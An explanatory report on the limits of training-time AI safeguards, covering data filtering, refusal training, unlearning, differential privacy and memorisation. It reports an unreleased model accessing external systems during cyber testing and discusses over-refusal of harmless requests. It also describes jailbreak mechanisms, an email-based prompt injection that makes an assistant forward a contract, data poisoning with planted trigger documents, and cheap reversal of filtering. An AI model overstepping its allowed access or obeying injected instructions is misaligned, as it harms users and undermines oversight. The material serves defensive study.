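# Why training an AI model to be safe is not enough to prevent data breaches and misuse

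## What does it mean to protect an AI system through training?

A large language model is a computer program that learned to produce text from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. The companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, try to make them safe partly by controlling what they learn. Before training, they remove harmful or private material from the text the model will learn from (data filtering). Later, they use examples or rewards to train the model to decline requests they prohibit (refusal training). Both methods affect the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. A protection built into the weights is a training-time protection. An added layer is a protection outside the model's trained behaviour, such as a filter that blocks a reply, an account ban, or a limit on which files a program may open.

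Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI in their daily lives, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Besides conversing, many of the newer products browse the web, read documents and operate other software. A model with these abilities can help a criminal or expose private information.

### From raw text to a product

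Developers start by collecting a very large number of documents from across the internet, deleting duplicates and cleaning what remains. Data filtering happens at this stage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two common filtering tools: keyword lists, which exclude documents containing certain terms, and classifiers, which are separate models that label text as harmful or harmless. Developers can also use classifiers later, to block text that the classifiers flag in live conversations. However, Clifford notes in *Preventing AI Misuse*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that developers can filter data only before training the model.

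The next stage is pretraining. The training software gives the model the start of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually followed more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, which takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and weeks or months. The result is a base model that can continue almost any text, including one that opens with a request for bomb-making instructions, because next-token prediction does not distinguish that request from one for a bread recipe.

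Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of sample conversations that contain the replies they want, including some refusals. Reinforcement learning follows. People compare replies, a second model learns from their comparisons to predict which reply people would prefer, and the training software adjusts the first model's weights towards replies with a high predicted score. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), describes this sequence in its taxonomy of attacks on AI, using OpenAI's InstructGPT as the example. In newer variants, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an AI system supplies feedback based on written principles.

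Refusal training takes place in both steps. If refusing a request for malware and answering a request for a recipe both score well, the weights shift to make those responses more likely. They can shift so far that the model also declines harmless requests, such as a medical question, which is called over-refusal. NIST's diagram labels the pretraining text as large in quantity and low in quality, and the post-training data as the reverse, so refusal training is a comparatively small correction to a model that has already learned from a very large body of text. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that current safety training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capabilities intact.

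The public uses AI models combined with a good deal of other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access, content processing and connections to other applications. If the extra software lets a model use tools and take many steps towards a goal, the result is an agent. The difference between model and system matters especially for breaches, because a company can install a very well-trained model and still have a system that leaks data if someone connects it to a folder it should not have access to.

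### Probabilities and permissions

A deployed model still does what it did in pretraining. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

P(reply | prompt) = p(t₁ | prompt) × p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

where t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the reply. Training can protect people only by moving these factors up or down. Refusal training raises the probability of the words that open a refusal when the prompt looks like a prohibited request. Data filtering keeps down the probability of passages that the model could have produced only by having learned from them.

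Memorisation arises from the same mechanism, but it works against the developer's interests. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines it as encoding particular training passages in the weights so that the model assigns them very high probability. Researchers commonly test for it by giving the model 50 tokens of a document and checking whether it produces the next 50. If each of those next tokens has a probability of 0.99, and the software samples from the model's own probabilities, the complete passage comes out about 61 times in 100. At 0.9 per token, it comes out about once in 200 times, so a model can memorise passages to different degrees.

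Refusals come in degrees too. Suppose that a model answers some prohibited request once in 1,000 attempts. Someone who sends it 1,000 times, with each attempt independent of the others, has a 63 per cent chance of at least one answer. (The numbers are invented, and a real adversary would not keep resending the same words anyway, but would look for a wording with better odds.)

Unlike a model's trained behavior, a permission check does not depend on how persuasively a request is phrased. When a program tries to open a file, the operating system checks whether the account it runs under may read that file, then allows or denies access. The check can still fail if an administrator sets the permissions wrongly or the software that enforces them has a bug.

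Not everything outside the weights is as firm as this. A classifier that screens conversations is itself a trained model. It typically returns a score, which the developer turns into a yes or a no by choosing a threshold. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's text, is also outside the weights, but it acts only by shifting the same token probabilities.

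### Four harms

Misuse is the most familiar threat. For example, a man who wants to defraud pensioners asks a chatbot to write fake but convincing messages from their bank. The user is the adversary, the victims are people outside the conversation, and refusal training is designed to handle this kind of request.

In another case, a model recites private text that it memorised. Someone types the opening of an old web page, and the model completes it with a stranger's phone number. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) reports this behaviour in the older Pythia models, but the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that Google's own test of a newer family found no personal information in memorised output. The adversary is again whoever writes the prompt. The victim is a person whose details were in the training text and who may never have used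 an AI system.

An assistant can also leak data that it was never trained on but has permission to read. Suppose an employee asks her assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message contains instructions, in text she does not notice, to forward a confidential contract to an outside address, and the assistant forwards it. The attacker is the author of the email, who never used the assistant directly, and the user is the victim. The user can also be the attacker. NIST describes how a chatbot's user can extract database rows that the chatbot was given only to summarise. Filtering the training data does not protect the contract, which was never in that data. Refusal training is less useful here than in the fraud case, since reading email and forwarding files are ordinary parts of the assistant's job.

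Finally, an agent may break into a system itself. For example, a company gives an agent a security exercise inside a test network, and the agent enters somebody else's server while trying to solve it. There may be no adversary involved, since the engineers' request was legitimate and nobody tampered with the instructions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports a similar incident, in which an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. If a criminal had directed the agent to the server, that would again be misuse, but with a more capable tool.

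### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and possession of the weights

The fraudster and the author of the email both use text to defeat a model, and people often confuse their methods. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. Prompt injection diverts a model from its user's task by hiding instructions in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, since some researchers also speak of direct prompt injection when users type the overriding instructions themselves. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, distinguishes the two attacks by objective: a jailbreak gets prohibited content past the safeguards, while an injection takes over the task. The forwarded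 contract, for example, could take over the task without containing anything a model should refuse to produce. The two attacks can also combine, as when injected text leads an agent to use its tools unsafely.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of tokens. The developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email are all part of that stream, and the model relies on learned tendencies, not a hard rule, to decide which to follow. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying "there is only ever 'next token'". The NCSC's own guidance, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, calls such systems "inherently confusable" and tells their operators to treat prompt injection as a risk that will remain.

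What an adversary can do also depends on who holds the weights. Users reach a hosted model only through servers run by its developer or another provider, which can monitor traffic, block replies and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and retrain it, and the developer cannot recall it, see how people use it or stop them from turning off a filter that came with it. Protections added in training are part of the weights, so they remain when someone downloads the model. This makes them more important for open-weight models than for hosted ones, but whoever has the weights can also modify them. Some hosted services let customers fine-tune a model, which NIST also counts as a way for an attacker to alter its parameters.

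### What training would have to do alone

Developers often add several kinds of protective layers. Input and output classifiers screen what users send and what the model returns. An activation classifier, or probe, reads the model's internal state instead of its text. Human reviewers judge flagged cases that the automatic tools cannot settle. Account monitoring lets a provider warn or ban users who keep sending requests that the filters block. Trusted access gives vetted users, such as medical researchers, capabilities that are blocked for everyone else. Permission limits determine which files and tools an assistant can use, and may require a person's approval before the assistant acts. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what a model can reach. Developers also monitor what agents do. OpenAI has designed its monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting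 something worrying, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

Two measures of a classifier's performance are recall, the share of harmful cases it catches, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. A developer who lowers the threshold for flagging a case to improve recall will usually raise the false positive rate too.

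Developers usually combine training with these layers. The Frontier Model Forum says its members typically use several protections together so that one failure need not cause harm, an approach called layered defence, or defence in depth. NIST goes further and suggests designing systems on the assumption that a model with access to sensitive data may leak it.

Training can make a large difference to the average conversation but very little to a determined adversary. Clifford reports that in the GPT-4 period OpenAI cut rule-breaking responses by 82 per cent, yet users jailbroke the model within 24 hours of its release. Those figures are several years old and are no guide to how current models perform. It is uncertain whether training alone would make each of the four harms rare enough to accept. The acceptable rate depends on the harm. An occasional insulting reply is a nuisance, but someone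 seeking a customer database or, in Clifford's example, a biological weapon may need to succeed only once.

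## What does filtering the training data prevent, and what does it miss?

A model trained to refuse harmful requests may still comply after many attempts. Filtering the training data protects better against someone who needs to succeed only once, because a model cannot recite a laboratory procedure or phone number it never learned. Whether this works depends on how much the filter catches and whether the model can get the same information another way.

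### How a filter works

A training set can contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read and very expensive to process with a large model. Filters therefore often work in stages. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter to remove biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

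The researchers had a language model compile a list of technical terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. A program then searched every training document for those terms. About 92 per cent of the documents passed this check and went straight into the training set. The rest went to a classifier, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled examples, and the pipeline discarded those that it scored above a threshold. The classifier used about 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the main model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 specialised chips.

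At this scale, catching most of the harmful documents can mean losing a lot of useful text. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a billion documents include a million harmful ones, and that a classifier catches 95 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. It removes 950,000 harmful documents and almost ten million harmless ones, and leaves 50,000 harmful documents behind. The classifier is more likely to wrongly flag a page about vaccines than one about football, because the vaccine page looks more like a page about weapons.

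O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little. Their strictest filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document that the keyword search flagged, 8.42 per cent of those in the main training phase and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final phase. When they used the classifier in the final phase, the share deleted there fell to 4.96 per cent.

Filters can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a news story with one medical paragraph can keep the rest. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject they wanted to preserve. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens damaged biology knowledge less than filtering documents did. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights,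 the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. The document-filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth.

### How much ignorance filtering produces

To test their filter, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, using unfiltered text for one of them. The researchers measured dangerous knowledge indirectly with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of harmless facts related to biological threats.

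A model could score 46 per cent on the test by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25 per cent for guessing randomly among the four options. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version that scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and they scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers saw no loss in the filtered models' general knowledge or common-sense reasoning.

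An alternative to filtering is to let the model learn everything and suppress the dangerous knowledge afterwards. The researchers tried this with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics. It did about as well as filtering on the ordinary tests, and slightly better on multiple choice. But when the researchers retrained the models on biothreat-related text, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the suppressed ones. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text with no connection to biology also brought back the suppressed knowledge, but had no such effect on the filtered models.

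This is a big improvement on earlier methods, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that it is not a large obstacle in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computation needed to undo the Deep Ignorance filter would cost less than $100. They also removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences, and found that restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80, even for the largest model. Both figures assume that the person already has suitable data and knows how to use it. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the bottleneck, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests, which are fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000 to make.

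Some evidence suggests that much less data is enough to undo filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text from the training data of a model with a billion weights, then retrained it on medical papers. After about 100,000 tokens, it matched an unfiltered model. However, they measured how well the model predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions. Prediction probably improves as soon as a model picks up the style of a journal article.

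Anthropic's own experiment had a more modest result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most accurate of the six detection methods they compared was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of what to flag. Running it over the whole training set would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller classifier. When they added the large model as a second step, the filter stopped working, and the trained model's score on dangerous questions rose slightly. They had tested their classifiers on AI-written documents, and they suspect that real web pages were too different.

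With the small classifier alone, accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33 per cent reduction, since guessing would score 25:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

The calculation is fair, but the unfiltered model had shown little dangerous knowledge, and filtering removed only a third of its lead over random guessing. Scores on the harmless tests did not drop significantly. The researchers left the question of retraining to future work.

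### Information from the prompt, and harm that needs no information

A filter controls what a model learns in training but has no effect on what it reads later. O'Brien and colleagues showed this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Models trained on filtered data answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. An assistant that can search the web may therefore find pages its developer removed from the training data.

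The researchers reply that a person who can find the page with a search tool does not need a model to read it. This is reassuring when one page contains the answer, but less so when someone must understand and combine many pages, which is what people use these assistants for. Circuit breaking stopped models from using a supplied passage, so it complements filtering, although no combination withstood both retraining and supplied text. The weakness could be useful for a hosted model, because a provider could filter dangerous biology out of the training data, then connect a database on the subject for vetted researchers only.

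Filtering also does little to prevent bad behaviour that requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite two other groups who filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data, and whose models were sometimes easier to push into harmful replies than models trained on unfiltered data. They hypothesise that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency to be abusive or comply with harmful requests can emerge from almost any text. A model may even need to have seen abuse to recognise it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

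Filtering the training data therefore does little to stop the man defrauding pensioners in the earlier example. He needs a polite, convincing letter that appears to come from a bank, and a model that can write genuine bank letters can also write that.

Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering also makes refusal training harder, since a model that knows nothing about a subject may fail to recognise it. They trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token filtering refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more harmless ones. The model trained with document filtering refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think the token-filtered model had learned to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. That is enough to refuse everything medical, but it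 would not help a model decide which medical questions are dangerous.

### Why programming resists filtering

Filtering out knowledge of how to enhance viruses would affect few customers, but many would notice if an assistant could not program. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, uses coding as its example of this conflict, because the skill that makes a model valuable to a software company also helps someone attack that company. A programmer repairing a security flaw has to understand how it could be exploited, and no classifier threshold can separate the two uses when they depend on the same knowledge.

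Removing explicit material about hacking would not necessarily remove the skill either. Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit security flaws. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and the ability came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. ITPro reports that Anthropic then tried to selectively reduce such abilities while training Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic described that model as less advanced than Mythos at cyber tasks, but still released it with safeguards that detect and block high-risk requests.

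In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) try to avoid choosing between keeping and removing such knowledge. They add small modules to a model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language, and direct most of what the model learns about each subject into its module. A provider can then switch off the cybersecurity module for the public and leave it on for a vetted security firm. With a module off, the model behaved much like one trained on filtered data. When the researchers labelled only part of the sensitive text, the modules worked far better than filtering, which leaves unlabelled text in the training set, where the whole model learns from it. But someone still has to decide what counts as cybersecurity rather than programming.

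A capable model may also reconstruct what a filter removed. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases quoted in the English pages it was trained on. Histories, news reports and textbooks on related subjects contain similar traces of dangerous subjects. A model that reasons well enough could in principle work out a missing step from basic chemistry, as a chemist could.

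The experiments so far suggest the opposite. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, as did Roland and colleagues in models with up to 5 billion weights and Maiwald and colleagues in protein models with up to 3 billion. Extra size improves an unfiltered model's performance on the sensitive subject more than a filtered model's, so the gap between them widens. But these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and most of the tests measured prediction or recall. The results are therefore weak evidence about models that can reason for hours and look things up, where reconstruction would be most plausible.

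Developers have published little evidence of what filtering prevents or misses. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading companies mentioned filtering harmful text, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the company's filters in three sentences, without figures. Despite this filtering, OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in both biology and cybersecurity, and relies on other safeguards to control those abilities.

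### Private data

Filtering for privacy has a different aim from filtering out dangerous biology, which is meant to keep the model ignorant of the subject. A developer who removes phone numbers still wants the model to know what a phone number is, but not to reproduce any particular person's number.

The usual test for memorisation looks for word-for-word copies, so it misses passages that a model reproduces with a few words changed. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) note in *Winter Soldier* that blocking exact copies does not prevent this kind of reproduction. The test also depends on the tester choosing the right documents and prompts. Membership inference methods instead try to tell whether a particular document was in the training data. Bouaziz and colleagues cite evidence that these methods do little better than chance on large language models, so failing to detect a person's data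 does not prove it was absent.

Researchers have extracted real private details from language models. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues obtained hundreds of exact passages from GPT-2, including names, phone numbers and email addresses, some of which had appeared in only one training document. In 2023, a team that included Carlini spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages, even though post-training had made it look much less prone to reciting its training data. These results are old, and the later findings on Pythia and Gemma 3 mentioned earlier differ from each other and come from different tests, so one model's rate of memorisation is a poor guide to another's.

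Repetition makes memorisation much more likely. Researchers at the University of North Carolina found in 2022 that models reproduced a passage occurring ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often, on average, as one occurring once. Removing duplicates is therefore among the most useful privacy measures, and it also saves computation. Another team, mostly at Google, had found that deduplication made models produce memorised text about ten times less often. Still, the GPT-2 results show that a model can memorise text that occurs only once. Exact deduplication also misses a phone number that appears on 50 differently worded pages.

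Developers can remove personal details from the training data. OpenAI says that it uses filtering to reduce personal information in its training data, though filtering probably doesn't remove all of it. Software can easily recognise an email address because it has a fixed form. But a paragraph about the divorce and illness of the only dentist in a named village identifies her without containing anything that looks like an identifier. Removing every name would do more harm than good, because people expect a model to know facts such as who wrote *Middlemarch*.

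### Differential privacy

Differential privacy avoids the need to recognise private text. It limits how much any single record can influence the trained model, whatever the record contains. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset with one record added or removed. The procedure is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible trained models:

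P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any given output, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. If both are zero, no record makes any difference, so the model learns nothing. At ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4, so if a model trained without your record has a one-in-a-million chance of producing your address, a model trained with it has a chance of at most about 7.4 in a million, plus δ. No form of refusal training offers a guarantee like this, which also covers anything someone later does with the model, including jailbreaking or retraining it, provided they do not bring in the private record from elsewhere.

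To achieve this, the training software limits how much each record can change the weights at each step, then adds random noise to the combined update. The noise hides individual records but also obscures the patterns the developer wants the model to learn, and compensating for this takes more data and computation.

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, has a billion weights and was trained from scratch with differential privacy, with ε at most 2 and δ around one in ten billion. Google detected no memorisation when it prompted the model with 50-token openings from the training data. However, this protection made the model less useful. Google put its usefulness at about the level of non-private models from five years earlier, and it scored clearly below Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size.

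The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. If someone's details appear in five sequences, the limit on their combined influence rises from e² to e¹⁰, or from about 7 to about 22,000, which is too high to offer much protection. Deduplication therefore remains important even with differential privacy. Differential privacy also does not help against misuse, because it preserves general patterns, including dangerous knowledge that appears in many documents.

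### Removing knowledge after training

Sometimes a developer discovers only after training that the data contained something it should not have. A person may ask a company to delete her details, or a test may reveal a dangerous ability. Retraining from scratch is the thorough solution, but it is expensive. Machine unlearning adjusts the finished model to remove particular knowledge at lower cost. Circuit breaking is one such method. Another widely tested method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal state towards a random direction when the text concerns the unwanted subject, and is designed to leave it unchanged otherwise.

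Unlearning often appears more effective than it is. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, a model treated with the unlearning method RMU was at first much worse at medical text than the filtered models, but its performance recovered almost immediately once retraining began. At 1.8 billion weights, restoring medical knowledge after RMU took about a thirteenth as much text as after token filtering, and two-thirds as much as after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues report that researchers have consistently undone earlier methods of this kind within several hundred training steps.

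This is probably because unlearning mostly changes how a model uses information and leaves the information itself in the weights. Unlearning is therefore a weak solution for the person who wants her details deleted. They may stop appearing in ordinary conversations, but someone who has the weights may still be able to recover them.

Glarou and Jaggi get better results by starting earlier. While training their models on filtered text, they followed every fiftieth step with one that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. For the model with a billion weights, this raised the text needed for recovery from about 100,000 tokens to 2.1 million. Applying RMU to the filtered model after training raised it only to 150,000. Their method damaged the model's knowledge of biology somewhat more than filtering did, and they have tested it only with medicine and on small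 models. Two million tokens is also not much text, perhaps 20 books.

### Planted documents

Unwanted text can end up in training data by accident, but because developers collect that data from the open internet, someone can also plant documents there to change how a future model behaves. This is known as data poisoning. People had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, so larger training sets would be safer.

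In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could train a model to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. That was enough at every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest, the planted documents made up roughly 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. The researchers chose gibberish because it is harmless and easy to measure. It is still unclear whether so few documents could teach a model something more complicated, such as ignoring its safety training, or whether the number stays constant in much larger models.

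The finding means that a filter may catch a high percentage of planted documents and still let through enough for an attack to work. If it catches 99 per cent, an attacker who publishes 25,000 documents still gets 250 through. A filter that searches for dangerous subjects may not catch any, because planted documents don't have to mention those subjects.

Training text can teach a model a behaviour that the text doesn't contain. Bouaziz and colleagues planted text that made up less than 0.005 per cent of the training tokens, and the models learned to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. A filter that compared every training document with the secret prompt and response would have found nothing to remove. The researchers wanted the owner of a dataset to be able to prove that someone had trained a model on it. Their method requires knowledge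 of the model's design, and they tested it only on models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

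## Why does refusal training leave gaps, and how large are they?

Data filtering cannot remove skills such as programming and letter-writing, which ordinary customers use as well as criminals, so developers rely on refusal training to control how a model uses them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, still failed to refuse about one in twelve requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests. Such failures have several causes, some easier to fix than others.

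### Helpfulness and refusal compete

A developer trains the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims rarely conflict in an ordinary conversation. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that many jailbreaks work by making them conflict. The user adds a harmless-looking instruction about the form of the answer, which the model has learned to follow. Once the answer has begun in a helpful tone, a refusal would be an unlikely continuation, so what the model learned in pretraining also makes a refusal less likely.

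Researchers tested this by keeping the form of one attack and reversing its instructions. GPT-4's failure rate on 32 test requests fell from 25 per cent to zero, so the instructions, not just the odd format, had caused the failures.

The conflict is built into the training. In simplified form, OpenAI trained InstructGPT to maximise

approval − λ × drift + μ × prediction

Approval is the score from the model that predicts people's preferences. Drift is how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and prediction is how well it continues ordinary text. The developer chooses λ and μ. Without the drift term, the model might learn to produce strange text that scores well, but the term also limits the changes needed to make the model refuse. Wei and colleagues argue that more data or a larger model will not remove this trade-off, because it comes from what the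 training rewards. They suggest that developers may have to introduce human values during pretraining.

A better algorithm may not help much either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the highest approval score a model can reach for each amount of drift. On a safety dataset and a summarisation dataset, an existing method that generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one came close to this limit. However, the calculation assumes an ideal score. In practice, developers can still improve the score or accept more drift.

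### Ability reaches further than refusal

Refusal training uses far fewer and less varied examples than pretraining, so a model may understand a harmful request in a language, format or code that its refusal training never covered, and answer it. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation. In their tests, GPT-4 answered about a third of the harmful requests written in a common computer encoding instead of plain English. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, usually could not understand the encoded requests, so this vulnerability appeared only in GPT-4.

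Developers can train a model to resist a known attack, but the model may remain vulnerable to others. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and role-play attacks that often worked on GPT-4 almost never worked on Claude. Yet at least one other method succeeded for each of the 32 harmful requests tested. Claude also refused a harmless question in the same role-play format, which suggests that it had partly learned to recognise the format instead of the harm.

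These models are long out of date, but a newer experiment found a similar problem. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, started with three models that refused all 100 harmful requests in a test set when the wording was plain. They then trained the models further on plainly worded harmful requests paired with safe replies. Against one method of disguising the requests, the failure rate rose from 88 to 98 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 99 to 100 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and fell from 98 to 96 for GPT-4.1 mini. Training on plain requests had not taught the models to recognise disguised ones. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also reports experimental support for mismatched generalisation.

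### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Refusal training can also change too little of the model's behaviour. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared refusal-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base models. Given 330 harmful requests, the trained Llama model began 96.1 per cent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

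The researchers then began each reply from the base models, which had no refusal training, with a short refusal phrase. The most effective phrase reduced harmful replies from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent for Llama and from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent for Gemma. Base models tend to continue a refusal because, in their pretraining text, people who begin by declining a request seldom go on to fulfil it. Refusal training can therefore reduce harmful replies by making a few opening words more likely, while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

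To see whether this had happened, Qi and colleagues measured how much the trained and base models differed at each position in a harmful answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) × log[P(t) / Q(t)]

P(t) and Q(t) are the probabilities that the trained model and the base model give to token t, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The result is zero when both models give every token the same probability. The result was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. When a reply already contained the start of a harmful answer, the trained models often continued it, and their rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to more than 50 per cent.

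Both steps of post-training encourage this shortcut. People who write sample refusals don't normally write half of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the software scores only the replies the model generates. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening for the software to penalise.

Qi and colleagues therefore wrote the missing examples, in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Training on these examples had effects deeper into the models' replies and often made the models more resistant to common attacks. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) builds on the finding that a model's internal state can still contain a signal of harm far into an answer. This signal is much clearer if software reinserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and it grows stronger as the harmful answer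 gets longer. A developer can use the signal to restore the refusal.

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) has the model assess a request and make a decision before it answers. Training then mostly changes the assessment, so the refusal no longer depends on a few opening words. The paper still describes current models' refusals as shallow, but it cites the 2024 study for this, so the claim is weak evidence about the newest commercial models. OpenAI trains its recent models to reason before they answer and reports that this helps them resist attempts to get around its rules.

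### Can training reduce the risk to zero?

Better examples and more reasoning may make harmful replies much rarer without eliminating them. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will still bring out a behaviour that training has made rare but not eliminated.

They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

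P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P is the probability that the model gives to a passage, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that the bad and good sources give it, and α is the weight of the bad source before anyone has typed a prompt. Refusal training makes α small. However, a prompt changes the balance. If the bad source is much more likely than the good one to have written the prompt, the model's next words will come mostly from the bad source. After a prompt s, the odds of the bad source to the good one are

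[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

The theorem assumes that α is greater than zero and that the bad source behaves badly whatever the prompt. On a scale from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good, its average score must never exceed some negative number γ. The two sources must also remain distinguishable. Each new sentence from the bad source must, on average, raise the logarithm of the odds in its favour by more than a fixed amount, β. Under these assumptions, for any small positive number ε, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most

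(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

Because α appears only inside a logarithm, making bad behaviour far rarer adds little to the length of the prompt. Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments with Llama models that log(1/α) could lie between 18 and 30, so the bad source would start with a weight between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. They put β between 5 and 20. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of roughly one to seven sentences. Making the bad source another 1,000 times rarer would add less than a sentence and a half.

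Refusal training may even make the bad source easier to bring out. In two of the researchers' experiments, β was about five times as large in the refusal-trained model as in the base model. They conjecture that training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, so that it takes fewer sentences to select it.

The theorem does not show that such a prompt is easy to find. The proof takes the prompt from the bad source, which outsiders cannot access and which may not exist as a separate part of a real model. Wolf and colleagues instead used a copy of Llama 2 that they had trained to behave badly, and its text changed the original model's behaviour within a few sentences. But their experiments concerned traits such as agreeableness, which have little to do with helping someone break into a bank. The theorem also covers only the next sentence the model writes, whereas a criminal may need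 pages of correct instructions.

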